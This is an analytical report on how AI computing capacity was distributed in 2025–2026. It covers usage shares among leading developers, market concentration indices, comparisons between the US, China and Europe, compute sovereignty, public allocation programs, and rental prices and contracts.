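OpenAI was the largest user in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100e were running at the time.

| Developer, December 2025 | Million H100e used | 90% range | Share of running capacity |
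|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running capacity. Their share would be 51% if only 12 million H100e were running, but 12 million is probably too low, so the five most likely used less than half.

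It may seem odd that Google could own almost three times as much capacity as OpenAI used and still give its own laboratory less. About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Google has said that its cloud business gets about half of its capacity for machine learning. Epoch AI assumes that 35% of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half:

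0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% × 3.4 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e

DeepMind's range is so wide because its two percentages are largely guesses. Meta's laboratory gets roughly half of the company's running chips, and most of the others run the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see.

The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by up to 25%. The estimate for Anthropic does include the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for them. If chips were counted by whose models they run rather than by which developer pays for them, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

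Other users, including other divisions of Google and Meta, accounted for about 10 million running H100e. Epoch AI suggests that likely users include smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and developers of AI for images, biology and robotics, but it has no breakdown. Nobody knows whether this group includes a sixth or seventh large user. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI laboratories, but Epoch AI has little information on how large these laboratories are.

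Users' shares can also change much faster than owners' shares, because a lease can move a whole data center from one user to another. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Based on the December figures, that contract would have raised Anthropic's capacity by a quarter and halved SpaceXAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use a much larger part of the world's capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI put their combined share at 15 to 20% of what was running at the end of 2025, and illustrated what would happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, a share that starts at 20% becomes, after t years,

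20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. It would pass 100% in less than six years, so the trend must end before then.

The evidence for the near term is fairly good. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which gave it the means to rent far more computing capacity. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year.

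The forecast that the two labs' share will rise is more believable than any date attached to it, because beyond a year or two the result depends on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. If the labs' capacity grew only 3.2-fold a year, the lower estimate of OpenAI's growth in 2025, while the world's stock tripled, their share would take almost 11 years to double. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold, as it did in the year to mid-2026, their share would double in about 19 months.

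### One number for each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) condenses a list of shares into one number by adding up their squares. Squaring gives large holders far more weight than small ones. For the seven named companies in the table of owners, it comes to

24.9² + 17.2² + 12.5² + 11.6² + 5.1² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,260

The other 22% of the capacity adds little. Even if every remaining owner were as large as CoreWeave, it would contribute only 22 × 4.3, or about 95 points. For the designers, the index is

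66.7² + 18.5² + 6.1² + 5.3² + 3.5² ≈ 4,870

If Nvidia's share were 65% instead of 67%, the index for chip design would be about 4,650. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value. That number is about eight for ownership and about two for chip design.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The commission's chairman said in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect. The previous version, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. The designers' index is far above both thresholds and the owners' index is below both, so the comparison doesn't depend on which one the agencies use. Even if chips that Epoch AI doesn't track made up 10% of the world's capacity, the designers' index would still be about 3,900, above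 both thresholds.

Chip design is much more concentrated than ownership because many owners buy from the same designer. Nvidia's share alone contributes about 4,400 points to the designers' index. In the owners' index, the same chips are divided among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and dozens of smaller companies. Becoming an owner is also much easier than becoming a designer. A neocloud needs money, electricity and chips from Nvidia, while a new designer needs years of work, a chip that performs well and software customers will adopt.

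The index can make chip design look more competitive than it is for buyers, because it counts chips that companies design for their own use. Google's TPUs lower the designers' index from about 6,800 to 4,870 by reducing Nvidia's share. But nobody could buy a TPU until 2026, so TPUs gave other buyers no direct alternative. In 2025 a buyer could choose only among Nvidia, AMD and, mainly in China, Huawei. Without TPUs and Trainium, the index for these three is about 7,700. TPUs also raise the owners' index from about 1,020 to 1,260, because they all belong to Google, the largest owner.

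A second difficulty is that the guidelines apply to markets, in which sellers compete for the same customers, and the world's stock of AI chips is not a market. For users, two correct calculations give very different results. If the market is all running capacity, the five developers contribute only about 325 points, which would suggest a field full of small users. If it is only the capacity that these five use, the index is about 2,200, which would suggest a highly concentrated field.

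For owners, it might be more useful to measure concentration among those that rent out computing power. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, xAI used its own chips and Google rented out at most about half of its capacity. If the rental market consists of half of Google's chips and all the chips owned by Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, the index is about 2,450. It falls to about 1,400 if the unassigned 3.3 million H100e outside China all belong to small companies that rent them out. The threshold of 1,800 lies between the two, so the available data can't show whether the rental market is highly concentrated. That would require knowing how many of its chips each owner rents out, which most owners do not publish.

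## How countries compare under different counts

The United States comes first in every count of national computing capacity, but the order of the other countries depends on what is counted. China has fewer machines on the TOP500 than Italy or France, but their combined speed is second only to that of the American machines. The European Union has nearly as many listed machines as the United States but a far smaller share of the world's AI chips.

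| | Systems on the list, Nov 2026 | Share of the list's total Rmax, Nov 2026 | AI capacity located there, Mar 2025 | AI capacity owned by its companies, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 163 | 38% | about 75% | at least 78% |
| European Union | 136 | at least 15% | within the remaining 10% | within the remaining 16% |
| Germany alone | 47 | at least 5% | within the remaining 10% | within the remaining 16% |
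| Japan | 46 | 8% | within the remaining 10% | within the remaining 16% |
| China | 18 | 12% | about 15% | just over 5% |
| United Kingdom | 13 | at least 1% | within the remaining 10% | within the remaining 16% |

The Rmax shares for the EU, Germany and the UK are minimums because they include only machines among the 20 fastest in June, in the file by Meuer and colleagues. Much slower machines also make the list. The location column comes from Pilz and colleagues and the ownership column from Epoch AI. The American ownership figure adds up the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. The remaining 16% includes smaller American owners such as Tesla, so Europe, Japan and everyone else together own less than 16%.

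### Why the order changes

China is seventh by number of machines because most Chinese owners no longer submit results. It is second by Rmax because of LineShine, which accounts for 2,198 of the country's 2,357 petaflop/s. The other 17 Chinese machines together sustain about 159 petaflop/s, less than Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. In November 2025, China's only large entry was the Sunway TaihuLight, in 24th place with 93 petaflop/s, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). China's share of the list's performance rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to 12% now, nearly all of it because one team chose to submit LineShine.

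China drops to third by Rmax if the EU is counted as one competitor. Seven EU machines in June's top 20 together sustain 3,048 petaflop/s, 29% more than all the listed Chinese machines. The EU has nearly as many systems as the United States, but only one in the class of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, which supply 56% of the American total of 7,400 petaflop/s.

Europe and Japan fall furthest when countries are compared by AI chips instead of supercomputers, because many of their listed machines are paid for by public research budgets, which can't match the hyperscalers' spending. Japan also falls because Fugaku, which supplies 28% of its Rmax, has no AI chips and so doesn't count toward its AI capacity.

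The American share rises across the table, from 33% of the machines to 38% of the Rmax to more than three quarters of the AI capacity. American hyperscalers hardly appear on the list, so the first two columns leave out most of the United States' computing capacity.

### Where the chips are

The location figures are the weakest in the table. Pilz and colleagues' catalogue covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although they believe its distribution is broadly representative. They warn that a machine's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines over the internet.

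The catalogue contains less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which makes the American share too low, and only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China, which makes the Chinese share too low. The American gap is probably larger. If the world's stock was about 6.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024, the catalogue held roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million of them. Google alone owned 1.36 million at that time, mostly TPUs, so the Google chips missing from the catalogue may have had as much computing power as everything in it. If most of them were in the United States, 75% is an underestimate of the American share.

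The catalogue is also dated, since the world's stock has roughly quadrupled since March 2025. Newer site data don't give a national total, but they also suggest a US lead. The five largest AI sites at the end of November 2026 were all in the United States and together had about 4.85 million H100e.

The missing American chips, together with differences in date and coverage, could probably explain the whole gap between China's 15% share by location and its 5% share by ownership. The two figures are nine months apart, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share of ownership has fallen over time. A catalogue of Chinese sites may also include smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. The gap therefore does not show that foreigners own two thirds of the chips in China.

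### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Including them gives China 1.3 to 2.6 million H100e, or 6.5 to 13% of the world's stock. Smuggling could more than double China's share, but even at the top of the range, the five American hyperscalers would own over five times as much computing capacity as China.

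Counting smuggled chips also affects who China's main supplier is. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after tighter US controls interrupted sales of the H20. By the end of the year Huawei had sold about 0.7 million H100e, and Nvidia and AMD accounted for the other 0.3 to 0.4 million in the legal total. Most known smuggled chips are Nvidia's. Adding even the lowest estimate of smuggling would make the stock of American chips in China about as large as Huawei's, and adding the highest would make it nearly three times as large.

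In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk article tested this the next day by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. Its author estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips in service are busy only part of the time, so the author divided by 55%, added the chips needed for training, and then divided by the share of all Chinese AI chips thought to be in operation at any moment:

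237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000

559,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two authors didn't share their numbers beforehand, because the last step multiplies everything by five based on a rough guess. The author considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible; 10% gives 5.6 million H100e and 30% gives 1.9 million. The check rules out a Chinese stock of half a million or 10 million, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2 million from 5 million.

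Later estimates are higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a study in which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the capacity available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. About 1 million of the 2026 figure is rented abroad, and the institute expects rented capacity abroad to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Capacity inside China would then grow from 3.6 million to 6 million H100e.

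The study also expects American designs to supply about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American, that leaves 2.9 million American and 3.1 million Chinese H100e in China. The country would then still depend on American designs for nearly half of its domestic capacity, despite years of investment in Huawei. China could most easily lose the rented capacity, because the US licensing rule of November 2026 now applies to such large rentals.

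Even the 4.6 million is less than the five largest American sites have. It is about 13% of the roughly 36 million H100e running worldwide in November 2026. The share in the ownership data is much lower, at 5%, mostly because that data covers only chips that Chinese companies bought legally, while the 13% includes every chip they can use.

The size of the American lead therefore depends on the unit:

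| Unit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Rmax, Nov 2026 | 7,400 petaflop/s | 2,357 petaflop/s | 3 to 1 |
| AI capacity by location, Mar 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Owned AI capacity, with smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 15.6 million H100e | 1.3–2.6 million H100e | 6 to 12 to 1 |
| Listed systems, Nov 2026 | 163 | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| Owned AI capacity, without smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 15.6 million H100e | just over 1 million H100e | 15 to 1 |

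The Institute for Progress gives another ratio, about 16 to 1, for computing power for training AI. It also estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, so a ratio of chips alone is a poor guide to the gap between two countries' models. The institute names distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, as a key reason why the gap between models is so much smaller than the gap in hardware. The Chinese government rejects the accusation that its developers do this aggressively.

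### What limits Huawei

Huawei can't easily make up the shortfall. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked next to the processor in most AI chips.

More memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce only a ninth as much computing power. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuitry, which would fit more transistors into the same area without a more advanced factory process. Its first AI chip of this kind won't arrive until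 2030.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's sales data, in which Huawei's 2025 sales were about 6% of Nvidia's by computing power. A hundredfold increase in those sales would bring Huawei to about six times Nvidia's 2025 level. The Council may have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output, since published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

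If the United States allowed the export of three million H200s to China, they would add 3 million H100e to the 1 million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that China couldn't produce that much itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States has accepted applications to export the H200 since January 2026, so China's capacity over the next two years may depend more on American licensing decisions than on Huawei's factories.

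### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first building started operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. Epoch AI could tell that the buildings were running partly from the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images.

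Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes the estimate. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet in use, can handle 286 megawatts. Reports put the share of rack space in use in the area at about 76%, which gives

286 megawatts × 76% ≈ 217 megawatts

for all four buildings, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects once the fourth opens in December. The campus's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) are of a similar size, so the power figure is probably about right. The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI infers about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs from Huawei's sales, because no satellite can see which chips are inside.

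Epoch AI found that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000 H100e, and Horinger had only 5.5% of its capacity. The ratio between them rose from 14 to 1 to 18 to 1 in under four weeks, so it helps to date such comparisons.

The electricity figures differ much less. Colossus 2 has about seven times as much IT power as Horinger but 18 times as much computing capacity:

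Colossus 2: 1,475,000 H100e ÷ 1,246 megawatts ≈ 1,180 H100e per megawatt

Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 480 H100e per megawatt

Each megawatt at Colossus 2 therefore supports about 2.5 times as much computing. Xataka cites a matching figure from SemiAnalysis for the efficiency of Nvidia's newest chips compared with Huawei's, and concludes that China's bottleneck is chips rather than electricity. That fits the evidence from Horinger, where Huawei seems to have built more cooling than its chips need.

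Two sites are still a poor basis for comparing two countries. Horinger has only about 2% of the 3.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress estimates are in China, while Colossus 2 has about 4% of the capacity running worldwide. China's chips appear to be spread over many smaller sites, so comparing the two campuses makes the national gap look wider than it is. The comparison is relevant to how much computing one company can bring together in one place, which matters for training the largest models. This gap between campuses may last, because Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100e for Horinger in early 2028. Huawei's sister campus at Wuhu should reach 151,000 by December 2027.

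Horinger, in China, isn't on the TOP500, although it has nearly twice the capacity of El Capitan at 8-bit precision. The list therefore understates China's position in AI hardware as well as America's.

### Three questions about sovereignty

Governments increasingly talk about "sovereignty" over computing, usually meaning that no other country should be able to cut off their access to it. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides the idea into three questions: how much AI computing capacity is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

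Three researchers took a census of the cloud regions of nine leading public cloud providers, which have about 70% of the world market. Cloud regions are clusters of large data centers that customers can choose between when they rent. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips for training models. Most countries therefore host no AI chips from these providers. European providers such as OVHcloud play a small part worldwide but a noticeable one in Europe.

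Anyone can repeat a census of cloud regions, because cloud providers have to tell customers what they can rent and where. The census can show which countries have nothing in the public cloud, but it doesn't measure how much capacity the others have, since a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out government machines and companies that keep their chips for themselves, as Meta did in 2025.

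Ownership matters because a data center's location doesn't settle who has legal authority over it. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data at the government's request, even if the data are stored abroad. If a German company rents chips in Frankfurt from an American provider, both the German and American governments can therefore demand the data it stores there.

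Counting by location, ownership or chip supplier can give different answers for the same machine, as with JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. It is in Jülich, Germany, and a German research center runs it. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, bought it, and its main chips and network come from Nvidia, a US company.

| Machine or site | Territory | Owner | Chip designer | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
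| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceX (American) | Nvidia (American) | 1,475,000 |
| Horinger | China | Huawei (Chinese) | Huawei (Chinese) | 81,000 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | EuroHPC (European) | Nvidia (American) | 23,500 |
| Maximus-02 | United States | Core42 (Emirati) | Nvidia (American) | 5,100 |

ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026) says the machine strengthens Europe's digital and scientific sovereignty, and on the first two questions that is true. European institutions decide who may use it, and more than 120 projects have applied for time. The article also says that JUPITER allows Europe to train the largest AI models for the first time. That is too generous. JUPITER is almost half as fast as LineShine on the TOP500's benchmark, but Colossus 2 has about 63 times its AI capacity, and 120 projects have to share it.

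All seven EU machines in the top 20 of June's TOP500 list use accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, as do El Capitan and Frontier. Among the ten fastest machines, LineShine and Fugaku are the only ones outside the United States with main processors designed in the country where they stand. Neither has AI chips, so they do little to make their countries self-sufficient in AI.

### Sovereign AI for sale

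Nvidia has made sovereignty part of its sales pitch. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* quotes its chief executive as saying, "Every country needs sovereign AI." The company has supplied projects in countries including Denmark, Thailand and New Zealand. It says 35 supercomputers that use its technology are in development across Europe, and it also lists national AI systems in Saudi Arabia and a data center in South Africa.

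These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled that year to 20 million H100e, so about two thirds of it was new, and Nvidia supplied 65% of the new capacity. If sovereign customers paid average prices, they received

20 million × 2/3 × 65% × 15% ≈ 1.3 million H100e

This is more computing capacity than Chinese companies had bought legally by the end of 2025. But every government program outside the United States had to share it, and Colossus 2 alone now has more.

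Europe's largest plan is for AI "gigafactories", public-private computing centers with more than 100,000 AI chips each. *China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut* (Pandey, 2026) gives the original budget as €20 billion. By November 2026, the European Commission was planning seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. The EU's strategy document compares their planned size with that of the leading AI facilities of the time, which it lists as having up to 25,000 chips. Unless it meant only European facilities, that figure was out of date from the start, because Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips by March 2025.

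If each gigafactory had 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e per chip, the seven together would have

7 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.75 million H100e

That would be about 75 JUPITERs, a very large increase for European researchers and companies. It would be only a fifth more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. Newer chips would raise the figure, but they would raise everyone else's too. At about $37,000 each, the 700,000 chips would cost $26 billion, so most of the budget could go to an American chip designer.

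The main objection to sovereign AI projects is that they can leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label. It finds that they can give a country more control over its infrastructure, its data and the models it runs, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. Tech Policy Press calls the result "sovereignty as a service". For example, a government that stops renting from Microsoft and buys from Nvidia owns its computing capacity but still depends on a foreign company for chips.

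Supporters of national capacity mostly accept that full independence is out of reach. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* states that no country can claim to be fully self-sufficient in AI. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries outside the United States and China need only enough shared computing capacity to make their dependence reversible. A government with no capacity of its own has little leverage when a foreign provider ignores its rules, because it can't do without the service, but having some to fall back on would let it credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

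The supporters have the better argument on cloud providers, and the critics on chips. A European hospital or ministry that loses access to an American cloud could move its most important work to a European data center, and it hardly matters who designed the chips there as long as they are already installed. But if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that can't buy new chips would see its share fall to about a seventh of its current level within two years, even if every chip it owned kept working. National capacity therefore protects a country's access to services much better than its place in AI development.

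China has gone furthest toward removing dependence on foreign chip designers. Horinger's territory, owner and chips are all Chinese, but with those chips it needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. Europe has no chip designer with output close to Huawei's, so it would start from further behind.

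## Who gets access to computing capacity, and on what terms

Most people who use AI chips, in any country, rely on chips that someone else owns. A scientist can apply for free time on a public supercomputer, and reviewers decide whether the project deserves it. A company that owns chips usually supplies its own teams first, then customers with long contracts, and rents out what is left by the hour.

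### Time awarded by scientific review

INCITE is a US Department of Energy program that awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, the second- and third-fastest American supercomputers. Researchers and companies from any country may apply. An international panel of scientists judges each proposal's merit and likely impact, while staff at the computing centers check whether the software can make good use of the machine. Applicants must show that they need a machine this large. They pay nothing unless they want to keep their results proprietary, in which case they pay the full cost.

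The INCITE program awards time in node-hours, each equal to one hour on one server. For 2026 it chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, which together asked for more than 141 million node-hours, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier. A team studying the outer protein of HIV got 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier, and the fusion company Type One Energy got 1.1 million. A nuclear physics project received one of the larger awards listed by INCITE (2026), with 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier.

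A Frontier node has four MI250X chips, each worth about 0.19 H100e. For AI work, a million node-hours therefore comes to

1,000,000 × 4 × 0.193 ≈ 770,000 H100e-hours

or slightly more than 1,000 H100s running for 30 days. For simulation the award is worth far more. On HPL, the same chips do as much work as H100s would in about 3.6 million hours.

The main drawback is the wait. Applications for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, so successful teams wait more than six months to start. Researchers can request a smaller amount of "discretionary" time year-round.

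Europe's EuroHPC has a similar system. In its Regular Access program, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals by excellence, and EuroHPC JU promises winners access within four months of the cut-off date. Each award lasts a year. A separate Extreme Scale program offers very large allocations on four machines, including JUPITER in Germany and LUMI in Finland, and had two cut-off dates in 2026. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), EuroHPC awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects in its first five years. The average is about 62,000 node-hours, roughly an eighth of the smallest award INCITE normally makes, although nodes differ between machines.

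### How companies share out their chips

No outside panel reviews how a company such as Google divides its chips among cloud customers, its AI laboratory and its other products. Developers that rent their chips make similar choices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gave research the larger part of its capacity in 2024, then split its capacity about evenly between research and serving its users in 2025.

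Outside customers get chips through contracts of very different lengths. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market into three parts:

| Length of rental | Typical customers | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Anyone who finds free chips | Posted hourly price, often for leftover capacity |
| 3 months to 3 years | Startups, smaller AI laboratories | Negotiated price, often with part paid in advance |
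| 4 to 5 years | The largest AI developers | Clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more |

A 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A customer renting that much can influence the design of the storage and network, and the cloud company can use the contract to borrow money for the hardware. The chips are then unavailable to anyone else for years. In early 2026, large developers were also renewing their older H100 contracts and bidding for shorter ones, which left less capacity for smaller customers.

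A chip designer can also influence who rents its chips. Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The instruction, reportedly given verbally, applies to new contracts worldwide. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. Chinese customers already face worse terms. One source described a proposal to charge the Chinese laboratory Moonshot 30 to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

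### Prices in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out, and half of the providers it asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In May, Epoch AI put the year's price increase at about 30% and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

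That figure is still roughly right for the H100 but far too low for newer chips. Between January and October 2026, rental prices rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to market data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In India, rates rose 20 to 70% in a year, which pushed growing startups into three-year contracts, as Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports.

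By April 2026, that year's increase in H100 rental prices had reversed only part of their earlier fall. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

The rental market has eased since October. Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. These prices come from the head of a startup that tracks them, who attributes the fall to new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which left Asian data centers looking for American customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply. In December, brokers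 told The Information that some AI startups had reserved too much capacity and were quietly trying to rent out the surplus (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

It is too early to say the shortage is over. The B300 still costs 58% more than it did a year ago. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports Elon Musk's claim that prices are falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and are rising for large, well-connected ones. Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out and rents chips, gave no figures and has an interest in high prices for large clusters. If he is right, a university looking for a few hundred chips is now better placed than a company that wants to train a very large model.

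### What a month on 1,000 H100s costs

A project that uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days needs

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 720,000 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs $1.44 million. Actual prices in October 2026 were higher and varied widely. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs collected providers' list prices, and Nebius' new rate comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

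| Price in October 2026 | Per H100-hour | 1,000 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $1.97 million |
| Lambda and Runpod, list price | $3.99 | $2.87 million |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $3.24 million |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.97 | $4.30 million |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $4.95 million |

Few research grants could cover even the lowest of these. In its 2023 call for core computer science research, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) capped "small" projects at $600,000 and three years. At $2.74 an hour, that full amount would rent 1,000 H100s for nine days, with nothing left for salaries. Replacing an INCITE award of a million Frontier node-hours with rented H100s for AI work would cost about $2.1 million, more than three such grants.

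The length of the contract can be a bigger obstacle than the hourly price. If a provider will rent 1,000 H100s only for a full year, the bill at March's price of $2.35 per chip per hour is $20.6 million. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance, which in this case is more than $5 million. A university that needs the chips for a month can't easily justify a year-long contract, even if the hourly price is good.

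### Public buyers in the same queue

Public laboratories that buy their own machines compete with hyperscalers for the same hardware. According to ITPro, the TOP500 attributes the record low of 27 new systems in November 2026 to the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get because hyperscalers dominate the market.

In the first half of 2026, revenue from scientific computing systems rose by 19.9% while the number of systems sold rose by only 4.4%, according to Hyperion Research figures in Head Topics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE* (2026). The average system therefore cost about 15% more. Some of the increase paid for larger systems, but processors, memory and storage also became more expensive. Hyperion's analysts suggest that some centers are saving money by buying chips one or two generations old. They expect about 1.2 million GPUs to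 be in use for scientific computing by the end of 2026, out of 18 to 20 million worldwide.

The shortage probably only partly explains the weak list. The previous record low was in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and national laboratories replace their largest machines only every several years. Oak Ridge's next one, Discovery, is due in 2028.

A laboratory can get scarce hardware sooner by sharing it with the company that designs it. Oak Ridge did this with Lux, one of the few newcomers to the Top500 in November. AMD gets about half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The other half supports the Department of Energy's AI program for science.

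### Renting from rivals and investors

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford long contracts, but several of the companies they rent from also compete with them or own part of them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini.

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue, along with certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's own cloud services, and in exchange they got computing capacity, sometimes at a discount.

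The staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and engineers. They could make it harder, for contractual and technical reasons, for OpenAI or Anthropic to change providers. They could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other firms don't have. The report described contracts and risks but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

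Some of the evidence since then suggests that developers depend less on any one provider. OpenAI added Google as a provider in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, in addition to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026. A developer with several providers can turn down bad terms from one of them, at least when the others have chips to spare.

Technical dependence is harder to escape. At the end of 2025, Trainium2 chips on one Amazon campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100e of capacity, according to Epoch AI, or about 42% of the total it used. Anthropic would have to adapt its software before moving this work to Nvidia's chips.

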